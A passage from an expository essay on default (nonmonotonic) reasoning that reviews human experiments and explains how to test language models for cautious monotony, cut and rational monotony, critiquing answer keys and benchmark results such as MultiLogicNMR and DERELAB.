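People also have trouble when default rules conflict. Marilyn Ford and David Billington studied people's strategies for such problems in 2000, using a scenario about life on another planet, and found that participants had great difficulty. Researchers have since put their questions to language models. Ford (2005), in *Human nonmonotonic reasoning*, reports three further studies with similar results, although people did better when they already knew which classes contained which. She also found that some people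 reached reasonable conclusions by comparing the logical strength of the arguments when the usual principle of preferring the more specific rule gave no answer. *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* reports experiments that supported a limited form of chaining but not the predictions about specificity.

### What averages can hide

In Pfeifer and Kleiter's prom experiment, the average lower limit that students gave for each question had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct one, yet about half of the individual answers were incoherent. Errors can cancel out in an average, so a group can appear to follow a rule even when many of its members break it.

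Suppose that 60 out of 100 people conclude B from A, 60 conclude C from A, and 60 conclude C from A and B together. The majority appears to obey cautious monotony. But the same 60 people may have drawn the first two inferences, and 40 of them may have rejected the third, while the 40 people who rejected the first two accepted it. In that case, two-thirds of the people who met the rule's conditions broke it.

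Conversely, a group can break cautious monotony even when none of its members does. Suppose Ann concludes both B and C from A, and also concludes C from A and B together. Ben concludes only B from A, Cara concludes only C, and neither concludes C from A and B together. Two of the three accept each premise, but only Ann accepts the conclusion. The same problem arises with threshold acceptance, where the threshold applies to a probability instead of a share of people.

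In *Rational Inference Patterns Based on Conditional Logic*, Eichhorn, Kern-Isberner and Ragni (2018) explicitly analyse studies rather than individual participants. They record which of four inferences the majority drew in each study and ask whether a ranking of cases could explain that pattern. In one well-known experiment, people were told that Lisa studies late in the library if she has an essay to write, and also if the library stays open. Only 38% inferred from her having an essay that she would study late, and 33% inferred from her not studying late that she had no essay. But 63% inferred from her studying late that she had an essay, and 54% inferred from her having no essay that she wouldn't study late. The majority pattern is therefore to draw only the last two inferences, but these percentages don't guarantee that any participant answered that way.

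The experiment with the journals has a different limitation. It compared two groups of different people, so it can't show any one person changing an answer. If the groups were otherwise alike, the extra information would have changed at least a quarter of the answers. The share could be higher, because some people might have changed their answers in the opposite direction. To measure how often people break a rule, researchers have to test each person on all its parts, as Da Silva Neves and his colleagues did.

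### Is human practice a standard for machines?

AI researchers developed logics of default reasoning partly because people seem to cope so well with exceptions. In *What should default reasoning be, by default?* (1997), Pelletier and Elio point out that these researchers then relied on their own intuitions instead of studying how people reason. Pelletier and Elio reject two defences of this practice: that a theorist's intuitions are enough, and that people's performance is irrelevant to a theory of ideal reasoning.

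Elio and Pelletier (1996) argue that the default conclusions people draw define what an artificial agent should achieve. They think default reasoning differs in this respect from deduction, where we can check a proof without asking whether people find it convincing. Pelletier and Elio (2005) continue the argument in *The case for psychologism in default and inheritance reasoning*. Psychologism is the view that the laws of logic depend on how people think.

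Their argument is strong against answer keys based on a few experts' intuitions. If researchers say that block B is on the table and many sensible people disagree, the researchers should give a reason. But we can also check how often a default conclusion turns out to be true, or whether the probabilities behind it are coherent. The student who thinks that 70% of the guests with glasses wear suits, when at least 96.9% must, has made a mistake even if most other students agree with her.

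People also make inferences that we would not want a machine to make. Many participants accepted chaining, which would lead a reasoner to conclude that penguins fly because penguins are birds and birds fly. In *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, Ford questions the assumption that people find defeasible reasoning easy, because they readily jump to conclusions but often reason poorly when the information conflicts.

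Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Herman Veluwenkamp's *Reasoning Biases, Non-Monotonic Logics and Belief Revision* (2017) also examines belief bias, people's tendency to hold on to what they already believe and reject information that contradicts it. It concludes that preferential logic, the logic of System P, describes this tendency less well than a theory of belief revision in which a reasoner screens new information before accepting it. This conclusion is about how people reason and doesn't show that a machine should share the bias.

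People may not want machines to reason as they do. In 1993, Elio and Pelletier asked some participants what a robot should conclude, and on two of the four problems these participants were more inclined than the others to answer "can't tell". An evaluator who wants to follow human judgement would have to choose between how people reason and how they think a robot should.

Pfeifer and Kleiter defend System P as a theory of competence, meaning how people would reason without limits on memory and attention. This allows for mistakes, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If researchers count answers that fit the rules as evidence of competence and dismiss the others as slips, they are already using the rules as the standard. Wheeler's *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, however, rejects the idea that logic supplies norms for reasoning as such, and treats how to apply a logic as a separate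 question.

Experiments on people are more useful for showing how readers understand a question. If most readers take "not normally green" to mean "normally not green", an evaluator who uses that wording can't assume that a model's answer reveals a violation of rational monotony.

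## How can a language model be tested for them?

An evaluator can test a language model for cautious monotony and cut by asking three questions about one story in separate conversations and comparing the answers. Testing for rational monotony also requires evidence of what the model does not infer. For any of these tests, we need to know whether a model that fails has made a mistake, and how often a good model would fail by chance.

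### Do norms of coherence apply to a language model?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational too. Its task is to match the writing of many people who contradict each other, so a model that reproduces the contradictions may be doing its task well.

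Hofweber and colleagues think this changes when developers train the model further to be truthful, for example by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be true. The model's internal states then have truth as a goal, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Their argument assumes, without defending the assumption, that these internal states represent the world at all.

They use the same goal to argue that the model's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. We can score its inaccuracy by squaring each number's distance from the truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and adding the results. The score is 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. If the model had said 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, the scores would have been 0.405 and 0.605, so it would have been more accurate either way. The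 philosopher James Joyce proved that any set of probabilities that breaks the laws of probability can be improved like this.

The argument implies that a model has made a mistake if the probability it assigns falls further than the laws of probability allow. It doesn't establish cautious monotony, because a reasoner with coherent probabilities and a fixed threshold can break that rule.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms about changing one's beliefs apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) treats text in the prompt as evidence and finds that larger and more capable models update more coherently, even though the models had only been pre-trained. This doesn't show that the norms apply, since a model can conform to a norm that doesn't apply to it. But cautious monotony, cut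 and rational monotony compare what a reasoner would conclude from the same starting point given different premises, so testing for them doesn't require a theory of how models should change their beliefs.

An evaluator also has a practical reason to test for coherence. If a model changes its answer when a user mentions something the model already expected, the user can't rely on both answers, whether or not we call the model irrational.

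### What counts as the model's inference?

An evaluator could use a single answer, a majority of several answers, or a probability the model states. Most users see a single answer, but models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question may get a different answer next time.

A majority is more stable, but a bare majority is weak evidence that the model accepts a conclusion. Suppose it answers yes to B and yes to C in 60% of conversations each. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the probability of C given B could be as low as one third. Requiring at least 90% for both keeps it at 0.889 or above.

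Stated probabilities also let us measure how far a model's confidence in a conclusion falls. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well these probabilities reflect a model's other answers. They used 500 cases that involved screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, or predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some of which asked for a probability while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. With the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of the hidden number, especially in capable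 models. These results are more encouraging than those Freedman and Toni found with older models.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest calculating a model's degree of belief from the probabilities it assigns to its replies. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes and divide by the total for yes and no. This leaves out every other reply, which is a problem for our purposes. If a model gives 3% to "yes", 1% to "no" and 96% to "can't tell", its calculated degree of belief is 0.75, although it almost always declines to draw the conclusion.

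I would use repeated answers to decide whether the model draws an inference, and collect stated probabilities in separate conversations to measure the size of any change. Size matters because small inconsistencies are common. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' probabilities from their internal activity and finds that the estimates are rarely exactly coherent, though most need only modest adjustments to become so.

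### Three questions for cautious monotony and cut

Invented words prevent a model from answering out of general knowledge. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used sentences such as "the flugel was blimmed" for this purpose when they tested 29 models on logical inferences. We can do the same with a short story:

*Daxes are normally mippy. Daxes are normally torbid. Mippy animals are normally not torbid. Every animal has a form that states correctly whether it is mippy. Fep is a dax.*

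The evaluator asks three questions, each in a new conversation, and the model may answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

1. After the story alone: would you expect Fep to be mippy?
2. After the story alone: would you expect Fep to be torbid?
3. After the story and the sentence "Fep's form says that Fep is mippy": would you expect Fep to be torbid?

The case counts towards cautious monotony if the model answers "yes" to questions 1 and 2. The model then violates the property if it answers "no" or "can't tell" to question 3. The rule about mippy animals makes the test harder because it can lead the model to drop the conclusion that Fep is torbid after reading the form, even though the model already expected Fep to be mippy. As in the babysitter example, the form gives the user an ordinary reason to mention that Fep is mippy.

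The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of cases that count. If an evaluator writes 200 such stories, 150 of them count, and the model drops the conclusion in 12 of those 150, the rate is 8%.

The conversations have to be separate because the model's earlier answers would otherwise become part of its premises, and it might repeat them. The model should also have the same opportunity to reason before each answer. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason, so the answers to questions 2 and 3 could differ only because the model reasoned longer about question 3.

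The question uses "expect" because a model asked what follows with certainty could be right not to answer yes. Holliday and colleagues tried replacing "infer" with "deduce", "conclude" and three similar phrases, and the models' answers hardly changed. But they tried this on only one logical fallacy, and none of their phrases implies that a conclusion need only be likely.

The same three answers also test cut. A case tests cut if the model answers yes to questions 1 and 3, and the model violates cut in such a case if its answer to question 2 isn't yes. If the model expects Fep to be mippy, there are four possibilities.

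| Torbid, from the story alone | Torbid, after the form | Cautious monotony | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | obeyed | obeyed |
| Yes | No or can't tell | violated | doesn't count |
| No or can't tell | Yes | doesn't count | violated |
| No or can't tell | No or can't tell | doesn't count | doesn't count |

A model satisfies both rules if it answers yes to both questions about "torbid" or to neither. Kraus and colleagues proved that this principle is equivalent to the two rules together.

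The story about Fep is a poor test of cut, though, because it states outright that daxes are normally torbid. A better story would state only that daxes are normally mippy and that mippy daxes are normally torbid. The model would then have to take the intermediate step itself to answer question 2, but the form supplies that step in question 3.

To rule out a threshold as the explanation for a violation of cautious monotony, the evaluator can ask in a fourth conversation whether the model expects Fep to be both mippy and torbid. For cut, she can instead state that each rule holds for 99% of the animals it covers. At least 98% of daxes are then torbid, so a model that accepts anything more than 90% likely should accept that Fep is torbid.

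### Why rational monotony is harder to test

To test rational monotony, we need a feature the model has no expectation about. Suppose the story says that daxes are normally torbid and that some daxes are zorky and some aren't. The model expects Fep, a dax, to be torbid. If it doesn't expect Fep to be non-zorky, then it should still expect Fep to be torbid after learning that Fep is zorky.

If the evaluator asks whether Fep is zorky and allows only "yes" or "no", a model with no view may answer "no", and she can't tell this apart from a real expectation that Fep isn't zorky. Excluding the "no" answers may remove the cases that test the rule, but including them may lead her to record a violation when the model had a real expectation and was entitled to change its mind.

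Offering "can't tell" as an answer helps only if the model uses it properly. In *MultiLogicNMR(er)*, Xiu and Liu (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, got only 116 of 500 questions right when the correct answer was "Unknown". It is safer to ask the model in one conversation whether it expects Fep to be zorky, and in another whether it expects Fep not to be. If it answers no to both, it has no view.

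Even then, the model may rate Fep as probably not zorky without being confident enough to answer that it isn't. A coherent model could then drop "torbid", as in the city of 1,000 restaurants. The evaluator should ask the model how probable it is that Fep is zorky. If the model gives "torbid" 99% and "zorky" at least 10%, its probability for "torbid" can't coherently fall below 90% once it is told that Fep is zorky, because the exceptions are 1% of all cases and so at most a tenth of the zorky ones.

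### How chance produces false results

A model that always gives the same answer never violates cautious monotony, even though it hasn't reasoned about the story. If it always says yes, it also says yes to question 3, and if it always says no, none of its cases count.

A model that picks its answers by coin flip answers yes to both questions 1 and 2 in a quarter of cases, and violates the rule in half of those. More generally, a model that answers yes at random with probability *p* violates the rule in a fraction 1 − *p* of the cases where it answers yes to both questions. If *p* is 95%, it violates the rule in only 5% of those cases.

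Suppose a model's inferences are perfectly coherent, but each of its answers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If the model draws all three inferences in every story, it will also appear to violate the rule in 5% of the cases that count. Its answers on these stories will look exactly like those of the random answerer that says yes 95% of the time.

There are more false violations if some stories don't actually meet the conditions. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 stories the model draws all three inferences, and in the other 500 it expects Fep to be mippy but never expects Fep to be torbid. About 451 of the first 500 count, with about 23 false violations. In the other 500, about 24 count only because the model didn't give its real answer to question 2. It nearly always gives its real answer to question 3, which is no, so about 23 of these 24 also look like violations. The total is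 about 45 violations in 475 cases.

| Imaginary model | Share of cases that count | Apparent violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 0% |
| Always says no | 0% | undefined |
| Flips a coin | 25% | 50% |
| Says yes at random 95% of the time | 90% | 5% |
| Coherent, 5% errors, draws all three inferences in every story | 90% | 5% |
| Coherent, 5% errors, draws all three in half of the stories | 47.5% | 9.5% |

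### Controls

Asking each question several times reduces random errors. If the evaluator takes the majority of three answers, an error rate of 5% falls to about 0.7%, and the 9.5% in the last row of the table falls to about 1.4%. This works only if the model samples its words with some randomness, since otherwise it may give the same answer three times. Holliday and colleagues used such sampling and asked each question up to 20 times, stopping early if the first ten answers agreed (or the first five, for expensive models).

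Repetition can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, such as misreading a particular phrase. The evaluator should also vary the wording, the invented words and the order of the sentences. She can add a fourth version of the story that repeats a fact already in it, such as "Fep is a dax", instead of quoting the form. If the model drops "torbid" as often after the repeated fact as after the form, the cause is probably the presence of an extra sentence rather than its content.

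Someone should check the paraphrases by hand. Xiu and Liu used language models to reword their stories and then to check that the meaning was unchanged. In their published example, the original has a rule that a character, Sinclair, is normally *not* relieved, but in the reworded version Sinclair is likely to feel relieved. The original rules don't settle whether Sinclair is "not sorry", so the correct answer is "Unknown". The reworded rules imply that Sinclair doesn't express regret, but the answer key still has "Unknown".

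To catch a model that answers yes to nearly everything, the evaluator needs stories in which the model should withdraw a conclusion. She might add that cave daxes are normally not torbid, and then that Fep is a cave dax. A coherent model can drop "torbid" after learning this and keep it after reading the form, but a random answerer treats both stories alike.

Finally, a violation rate means little without the number of cases behind it. If a model has no violations in 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 1%. With 20 cases, the limit is about 14%, and if the test applies to only ten of those, it is about 26%. A model that often answers "can't tell" will have few cases where the test applies, and its rate could be low mainly for that reason.

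### Answer keys that break the rules

Most evaluations of defeasible reasoning use an answer key, and the key itself can violate cautious monotony. Turner, in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic*, gives an example, due to Jürgen Dix, that needs only three rules. We can read them as rules about a man called Leo:

- Leo is working, unless he is on holiday.
- If Leo is working, he is in Rome.
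- If Leo is in Rome, he is on holiday, unless he is working.

In answer set programming, the method behind many such keys, a rule with "unless" applies if the exception isn't among the conclusions. An answer set is a set of conclusions that the rules support in this way, the counterpart of an extension in default logic. The three rules have one answer set, in which Leo is working in Rome. If we add "Leo is in Rome" as a fact, a second answer set appears, in which he is there on holiday, so we no longer accept by sceptical inference that he is working.

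If a model infers by default that Leo is in Rome and that he is working, cautious monotony requires it to still infer that he is working after it is told that he is in Rome. The answer key would mark that inference wrong, so the key violates cautious monotony in the same way as Makinson's example in default logic.

Xiu and Liu's benchmark, MultiLogicNMR, uses keys of this kind. Its stories combine facts with rules such as "If someone is not gorgeous, then he is grieving, unless he is huge". A program computes all the answer sets, and Xiu and Liu score models separately on sceptical inference and on credulous inference, which accepts whatever is in at least one answer set. This improves on benchmarks that leave the choice unstated, where even a careful model has no way to determine which kind of inference the evaluator wants.

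In the benchmark's example about Sinclair, two rules block each other: Sinclair is not sorry unless he is not relieved, and not relieved unless he is not sorry. (Both rules have other exceptions, which don't affect the result.) One answer set contains "not sorry" and the other "not relieved", so the credulous key marks both as true. Adding "not relieved" as a fact blocks the rule for "not sorry", and that conclusion disappears. This breaks cautious monotony, and also rational monotony, since nothing in the story led us to expect Sinclair to be relieved.

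| Rule | Sceptical key | Credulous key |
|---|---|---|
| And | holds | can fail |
| Cut | holds | can fail |
| Cautious monotony | can fail | can fail |
| Rational monotony | can fail | can fail |

Cut holds for sceptical inference because adding a conclusion shared by all the answer sets keeps all of those sets. New ones may appear, but they can't add to the conclusions that all the sets share. The credulous key can violate Cut because a new answer set may bring a new conclusion. In Leo's case, "on holiday" follows credulously only after we add that he is in Rome. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* notes that default logic also violates the "or" rule, but this can't affect MultiLogicNMR because its facts never have the form "A or B".

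Turner proves that sceptical inference obeys cautious monotony if the rules are order-consistent. For a finite set of rules, this means that no statement may count against itself through a chain with an odd number of "unless" links. Leo's rules break this condition because working puts him in Rome, being in Rome supports a holiday, and a holiday rules out working. The rules about Sinclair also break it, although the rule responsible can never apply and does no harm.

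Xiu and Liu discard stories that have no answer set, but this wouldn't exclude a case like Leo's, which has one answer set before the addition and two after it. An evaluator who relies on such a key should therefore check Turner's condition or compare the answer sets before and after each addition. Comparing only the conclusions they share would miss some changes. *Properties of Stable Model Semantics Extensions* (Abrantes and Pereira, 2014) gives a set of rules for which adding a shared conclusion creates a third answer set but leaves the shared conclusions unchanged.

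MultiLogicNMR measures how well a model can work out the answer sets. It doesn't itself test cautious monotony, because it never adds a story's conclusions to its facts. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 51.9% on sceptical inference and 67.6% on credulous inference, while three computer science graduate students averaged 89.3% and 95.4% on a sample of 100 stories. All the models Xiu and Liu tested are now old. A model that reasons coherently could also score low because it treats conflicting rules differently from the answer key.

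### Accuracy on six questions

Other benchmarks ask very few questions about defeasible reasoning and score the answers only for accuracy. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers many kinds of rationality, from self-reflection to game theory, but its test of defeasible reasoning has only six questions, which Ford and Billington wrote for their experiments on people.

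OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, people 0.56, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 0.50 each. There were only six questions, so o1 got just one more right than GPT-4o. If we treat the six as a sample of similar questions, o1's four correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy between about 22% and 96%.

The models may also have seen these published questions during training. Zhou and colleagues changed the names and numbers in three of their other tests and found that most models' scores stayed similar, but they did not make these changes to the defeasible questions.

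To measure coherence, an evaluator would have to repeat each question that a model answered, adding a fact that the model had already predicted. Asking more questions would only make the accuracy score more precise.

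## Do language models keep a conclusion when harmless information is added?

No study seems to have tested a language model for cautious monotony or rational monotony by name. Freedman and Toni tested models for monotonicity, but they meant that a model should give a more specific claim a lower probability than a more general one. Other researchers have come closer by adding a supporting example, an irrelevant fact or a contrary fact to a prompt and checking whether the model keeps its answer.

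Whether either property applies depends on what the model expected before the information was added. The three most detailed studies don't measure those expectations, so we have to work out from the prompts which property applies, if either does.

### Supporting and unrelated examples

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested seven open-weight chat models from 2023 on generics, which are general statements without a word such as "all" or "most". They asked each model whether a generic such as "Birds fly" was true. If the model answered yes, they kept this exchange in the conversation, added one sentence and asked again. The added sentence was an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an example of a different generic ("Hoes can be used to cut grass"). They asked each question in three wordings and used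 the majority answer.

An unrelated example, such as a sentence about hoes, should not change whether a model accepts a statement about birds. But after reading an unrelated example, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Zephyr accepted fewer than half of the everyday statements they had accepted before. Supporting examples reduced agreement less, though it still fell significantly in all seven models. OpenHermes, which was trained on extra computer code, was the most stable and still accepted more than 85% of the statements after an unrelated example. Each model judged between 1,245 and 2,244 pairs of a statement and an example, so these drops are too large to be chance.

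If the models already treated "owls fly" as true, cautious monotony required them to keep their answer after reading that sentence. For the sentence about hoes, one of the two rules applies unless a model already treated hoes as useless for cutting grass. But the models were judging whether a general statement is true, not what to predict about a particular bird. A model could reject "Birds fly" as strictly false and still predict that Tweety flies.

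Part of the drop may also come from asking the question twice, since people usually repeat a question only if they doubt the answer. The study has no control in which the user asks again without adding anything. Leidinger and colleagues also tried a layout that left out the first exchange, and agreement still fell. In that layout, however, the models also began to accept statements they had at first rejected, even when the added sentence was an exception or an unrelated example. Switching in both directions looks more like general instability than a response to the added sentence.

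A second set of 260 pairs used placeholders, such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles have property P". The results look worse, with agreement falling below 20% in five models after an unrelated example and below 10% in Mixtral after a supporting one. But nobody can know whether birds have property P, and the researchers seem to have written the first "yes" into the conversation themselves, so a model that then answered "no" was contradicting an answer it hadn't given.

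All seven models also agreed less often after an exception. Leidinger and colleagues call this pattern human-like. That is odd, because they also say that people still accept "Birds fly" when they think of penguins, and that a classical reasoner would reject it.

### Irrelevant facts and exceptions elsewhere

A better test uses questions about an individual. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning. A typical question was whether we can defeasibly infer "David has a tail" from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". The models could answer only yes or no, and the researchers scored their answers against expert judgements in the literature. Each pattern had 20 everyday versions and 20 with nonsense nouns, such as "zarpies".

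On the 15 least disputed patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, while several smaller models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Five of the patterns add information that the experts consider irrelevant. The table restates these five in terms of Tweety and gives the average score of all 28 models on the everyday versions.

| What the prompt adds to "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" | Average score |
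|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5% |
| Tweety is a sparrow | 75.8% |
| Whales swim | 73.0% |
| Another bird may be an exception | 62.1% |
| Another bird doesn't fly, and Tweety is red | 60.6% |
| Another bird doesn't fly | 59.2% |

The models did worst when the prompt mentioned another bird that didn't fly, or might not. But none of the eight rules requires a reasoner to keep her conclusion about Tweety then. If she knows that birds fly and that Tweety and Polly are birds, she expects both to fly. Learning that Polly doesn't fly contradicts one of her expectations, so rational monotony allows her to reconsider her conclusion about Tweety. Many people do this. Elio and Pelletier's participants became less willing to apply a default rule after reading about an exception that resembled the case in question.

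The last two rows come closest to a test of rational monotony, because the prompts differ only in an extra fact such as "Tweety is red". The average score didn't fall when the prompt included the extra fact. That is encouraging, but an average can stay the same while individual models change their answers in opposite directions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored each question separately and didn't count how often a model accepted a conclusion but dropped it when the fact was added. Someone else could count this using the data they released.

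Most birds aren't sparrows, so a reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird might well expect Tweety not to be one. If she does, rational monotony doesn't require her to keep the conclusion that Tweety flies when she learns that Tweety is a sparrow. She should still keep it, but only because she knows that sparrows fly.

The averages also hide large differences in performance. Most of the stronger models could ignore the bird that didn't fly, but the May 2024 version of GPT-4o did no better than chance on that pattern, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse than chance.

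Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4, though neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. Their program writes stories in invented words and reveals one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers whether a certain conclusion holds ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). The program computes the correct answers by letting specific information override general information. When information conflicts and neither side is more specific, the correct answer is "unknown". The main test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

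Some of the stories describe a hierarchy of kinds. Suppose atools normally float, and zibbers and deraws are two kinds of atool. Information about whether deraws float should not change the model's answer about whether zibbers float. The table shows how often models changed to a wrong answer after an irrelevant fact of this type.

| Model | Easy stories | Hard stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | 31.9% |
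| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The newer and larger models almost never made this mistake. But these rates aren't violation rates for rational monotony. They include changes from "no" to "yes", and they leave out cases where a model drops a conclusion it shouldn't have drawn, because its new answer is correct. Many of the irrelevant facts are also exceptions elsewhere in the tree. If the model expected deraws to float, then learning that they don't float contradicts an expectation, just as with Polly.

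Each story took place in a single conversation, so the models also had access to their earlier answers and could appear stable by repeating them. Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest Gemma model in the test, rarely changed its answer after an irrelevant fact, but only 31% to 45% of its answers at those points were correct, so most of the answers it kept were wrong.

A model's confidence can change even when its answer doesn't. Sadhu and colleagues measured how much each new fact changed the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. GPT-5.1's probabilities changed about 1.3 times as much after relevant facts as after irrelevant ones. Qwen3-32B also reacted more to relevant facts in both easy and hard stories. Every other model they measured reacted at least as much to irrelevant facts in one or both types of story. A threshold reasoner whose confidence changes in response to irrelevant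 facts will sometimes drop a conclusion because of them, even if its confidence usually stays above the threshold.

### Reasoning steps, order and wording

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, and many did worse. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% when they answered directly, the average score fell by 11.14 points. Much of this drop comes from two Llama 2 models and Yi Chat 34B, which each lost 33 to 42 points. Without those three, the average drop is about 5.6 points. Both versions of GPT-4o improved, one by 17.4 points and the other by 5.0.

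The written reasoning shows what went wrong in some cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the premises that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird that doesn't, and that Henry is a quick hummingbird. It correctly concluded that Henry probably drinks nectar, but added that the inference was defeasible and so could be false. For that reason, it answered that we can't defeasibly infer that Henry drinks nectar.

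The same model refused to infer "Brave spiders spin webs" from "Spiders spin webs", on the grounds that the premise contained no information about bravery. This violates rational monotony if the model expects spiders to spin webs and doesn't expect them to lack bravery. But it may only have misunderstood the question, perhaps as one about whether spiders are brave.

Developers have trained many newer models, but none of these 28, to reason at length before answering. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight reasoning models with three ordinary chat models on 200 short inferences. The reasoning models did almost perfectly where textbook logic agrees with everyday judgement, but tended to follow the textbook where the two conflict. For example, told that 2 + 2 isn't 5, they would nearly always accept that if it is 5,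 a blue car is outside. Classical logic allows this inference, but few people would. Telling the models to judge by plausibility and common sense only partly corrected the problem.

Ozeki and colleagues didn't test what happens when the prompt adds information, but their results suggest a way that a test of cautious monotony could go wrong. A model that treats "would you expect Fep to be torbid?" as a request for proof will answer "can't tell" even if it assigns a very high probability to Fep being torbid. If it treats the question this way only when the prompt is longer, it will appear to drop a conclusion.

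Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that premise order also matters. In the plain pattern, models typically did better when "David is a dog" came before "Dogs have a tail", but the opposite order often worked better when the prompt included worked examples. Code Llama 13B's score on one chaining pattern rose from 0% to about 80% when the researchers swapped its two premises. Swapping premises leaves them logically equivalent, so a model that changes its answer violates left logical equivalence.

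Small changes in the question could matter even more. The researchers tried several wordings of the pattern in which another dog has no tail. The results for "defeasibly infer" had a correlation of 0.99 with those for "defeasibly conclude", but only 0.47 with those for "reasonably infer". The correlation fell to −0.05 when they combined all the premises into one long "if" clause and asked whether it was "reasonable to conclude" that David has a tail. So Holliday and colleagues' finding that such phrases hardly matter doesn't hold for default reasoning. An evaluator should keep the wording of the question exactly the same before and after adding a fact.

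Most of the models also failed to distinguish a defeasible question from a deductive one. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether "David has a tail" *deductively follows* from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". It doesn't, because some dogs have no tail.

| Premise | Question | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have a tail | Can we defeasibly infer it? | 80.5% |
| Dogs have a tail | Does it deductively follow? | 74.9% |
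| All dogs have a tail | Does it deductively follow? | 74.8% |

The models' answers barely depend on the question, so a high score on the plain pattern may show only that a model says yes when a rule and a case match, whatever the question asks. When the prompt stated that Tweety doesn't fly, the models correctly refused 87% of the time to infer that Tweety flies, so they don't just say yes to everything.

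### Facts that count against a conclusion

In the tests so far, the model should usually keep its answer. Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether models change an answer when they should. They sorted the new facts into five conditions, based on the model's previous answer and the effect each fact should have.

| Condition | Model's previous answer | Effect of the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Yes | Strengthens the conclusion |
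| Contrary | Yes | Weakens or defeats it |
| Redundant | No | None, though it sounds negative |
| Neutral | No | None |
| Uncertain | Unknown | Strengthens or weakens it |

The supporting condition comes closest to testing cautious monotony, although the model doesn't always expect the supporting fact. To test rational monotony, we would want to see how a model responds to a neutral fact after it has said yes. None of the five conditions in the stories about default rules covers this. The stories do contain neutral facts, but the analysis excludes these cases.

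They measure confirmation bias as the model's accuracy after supporting facts minus its accuracy after contrary facts. The table gives the results for stories about default rules.

| Model | Accuracy after supporting facts | Accuracy after contrary facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 55 |
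| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 1 |

Thinking before answering nearly removed Qwen3-32B's gap. Most of the change came from better answers after contrary facts, but the model also became less accurate after supporting ones. Thinking doesn't always remove the gap, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and has one of the largest gaps, but it got almost everything right in the stories about kinds.

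The 3.5% figure doesn't establish Sadhu and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5.1 almost never gives up a "yes" when it should. If the correct answer was "no" and the model said "unknown", they counted the answer as wrong, even though the model had dropped its "yes". They don't report how many wrong answers were of this type.

Another of their measures suggests that there may be many. For stories in which the correct answer changed between the first question and the last, they counted how often a model ended with its original, now wrong, answer. GPT-5.1 did so in 43% of cases and GPT-5-mini in only 2%. The two measures cover different questions, but it is hard to see how GPT-5-mini could keep answering "yes" after four out of five contrary facts and still almost never end with its original answer.

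The gap also can't distinguish confirmation bias from a preference for the word "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would be right after almost every supporting fact and wrong after almost every contrary one, so its gap would be close to 100 points. To separate the two, the researchers would need to know how models that have said "no" respond to supporting facts, which none of the five conditions tests. A model with confirmation bias would resist these facts too, while one that prefers "yes" would accept them readily.

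### Recognising a weaker case without changing the answer

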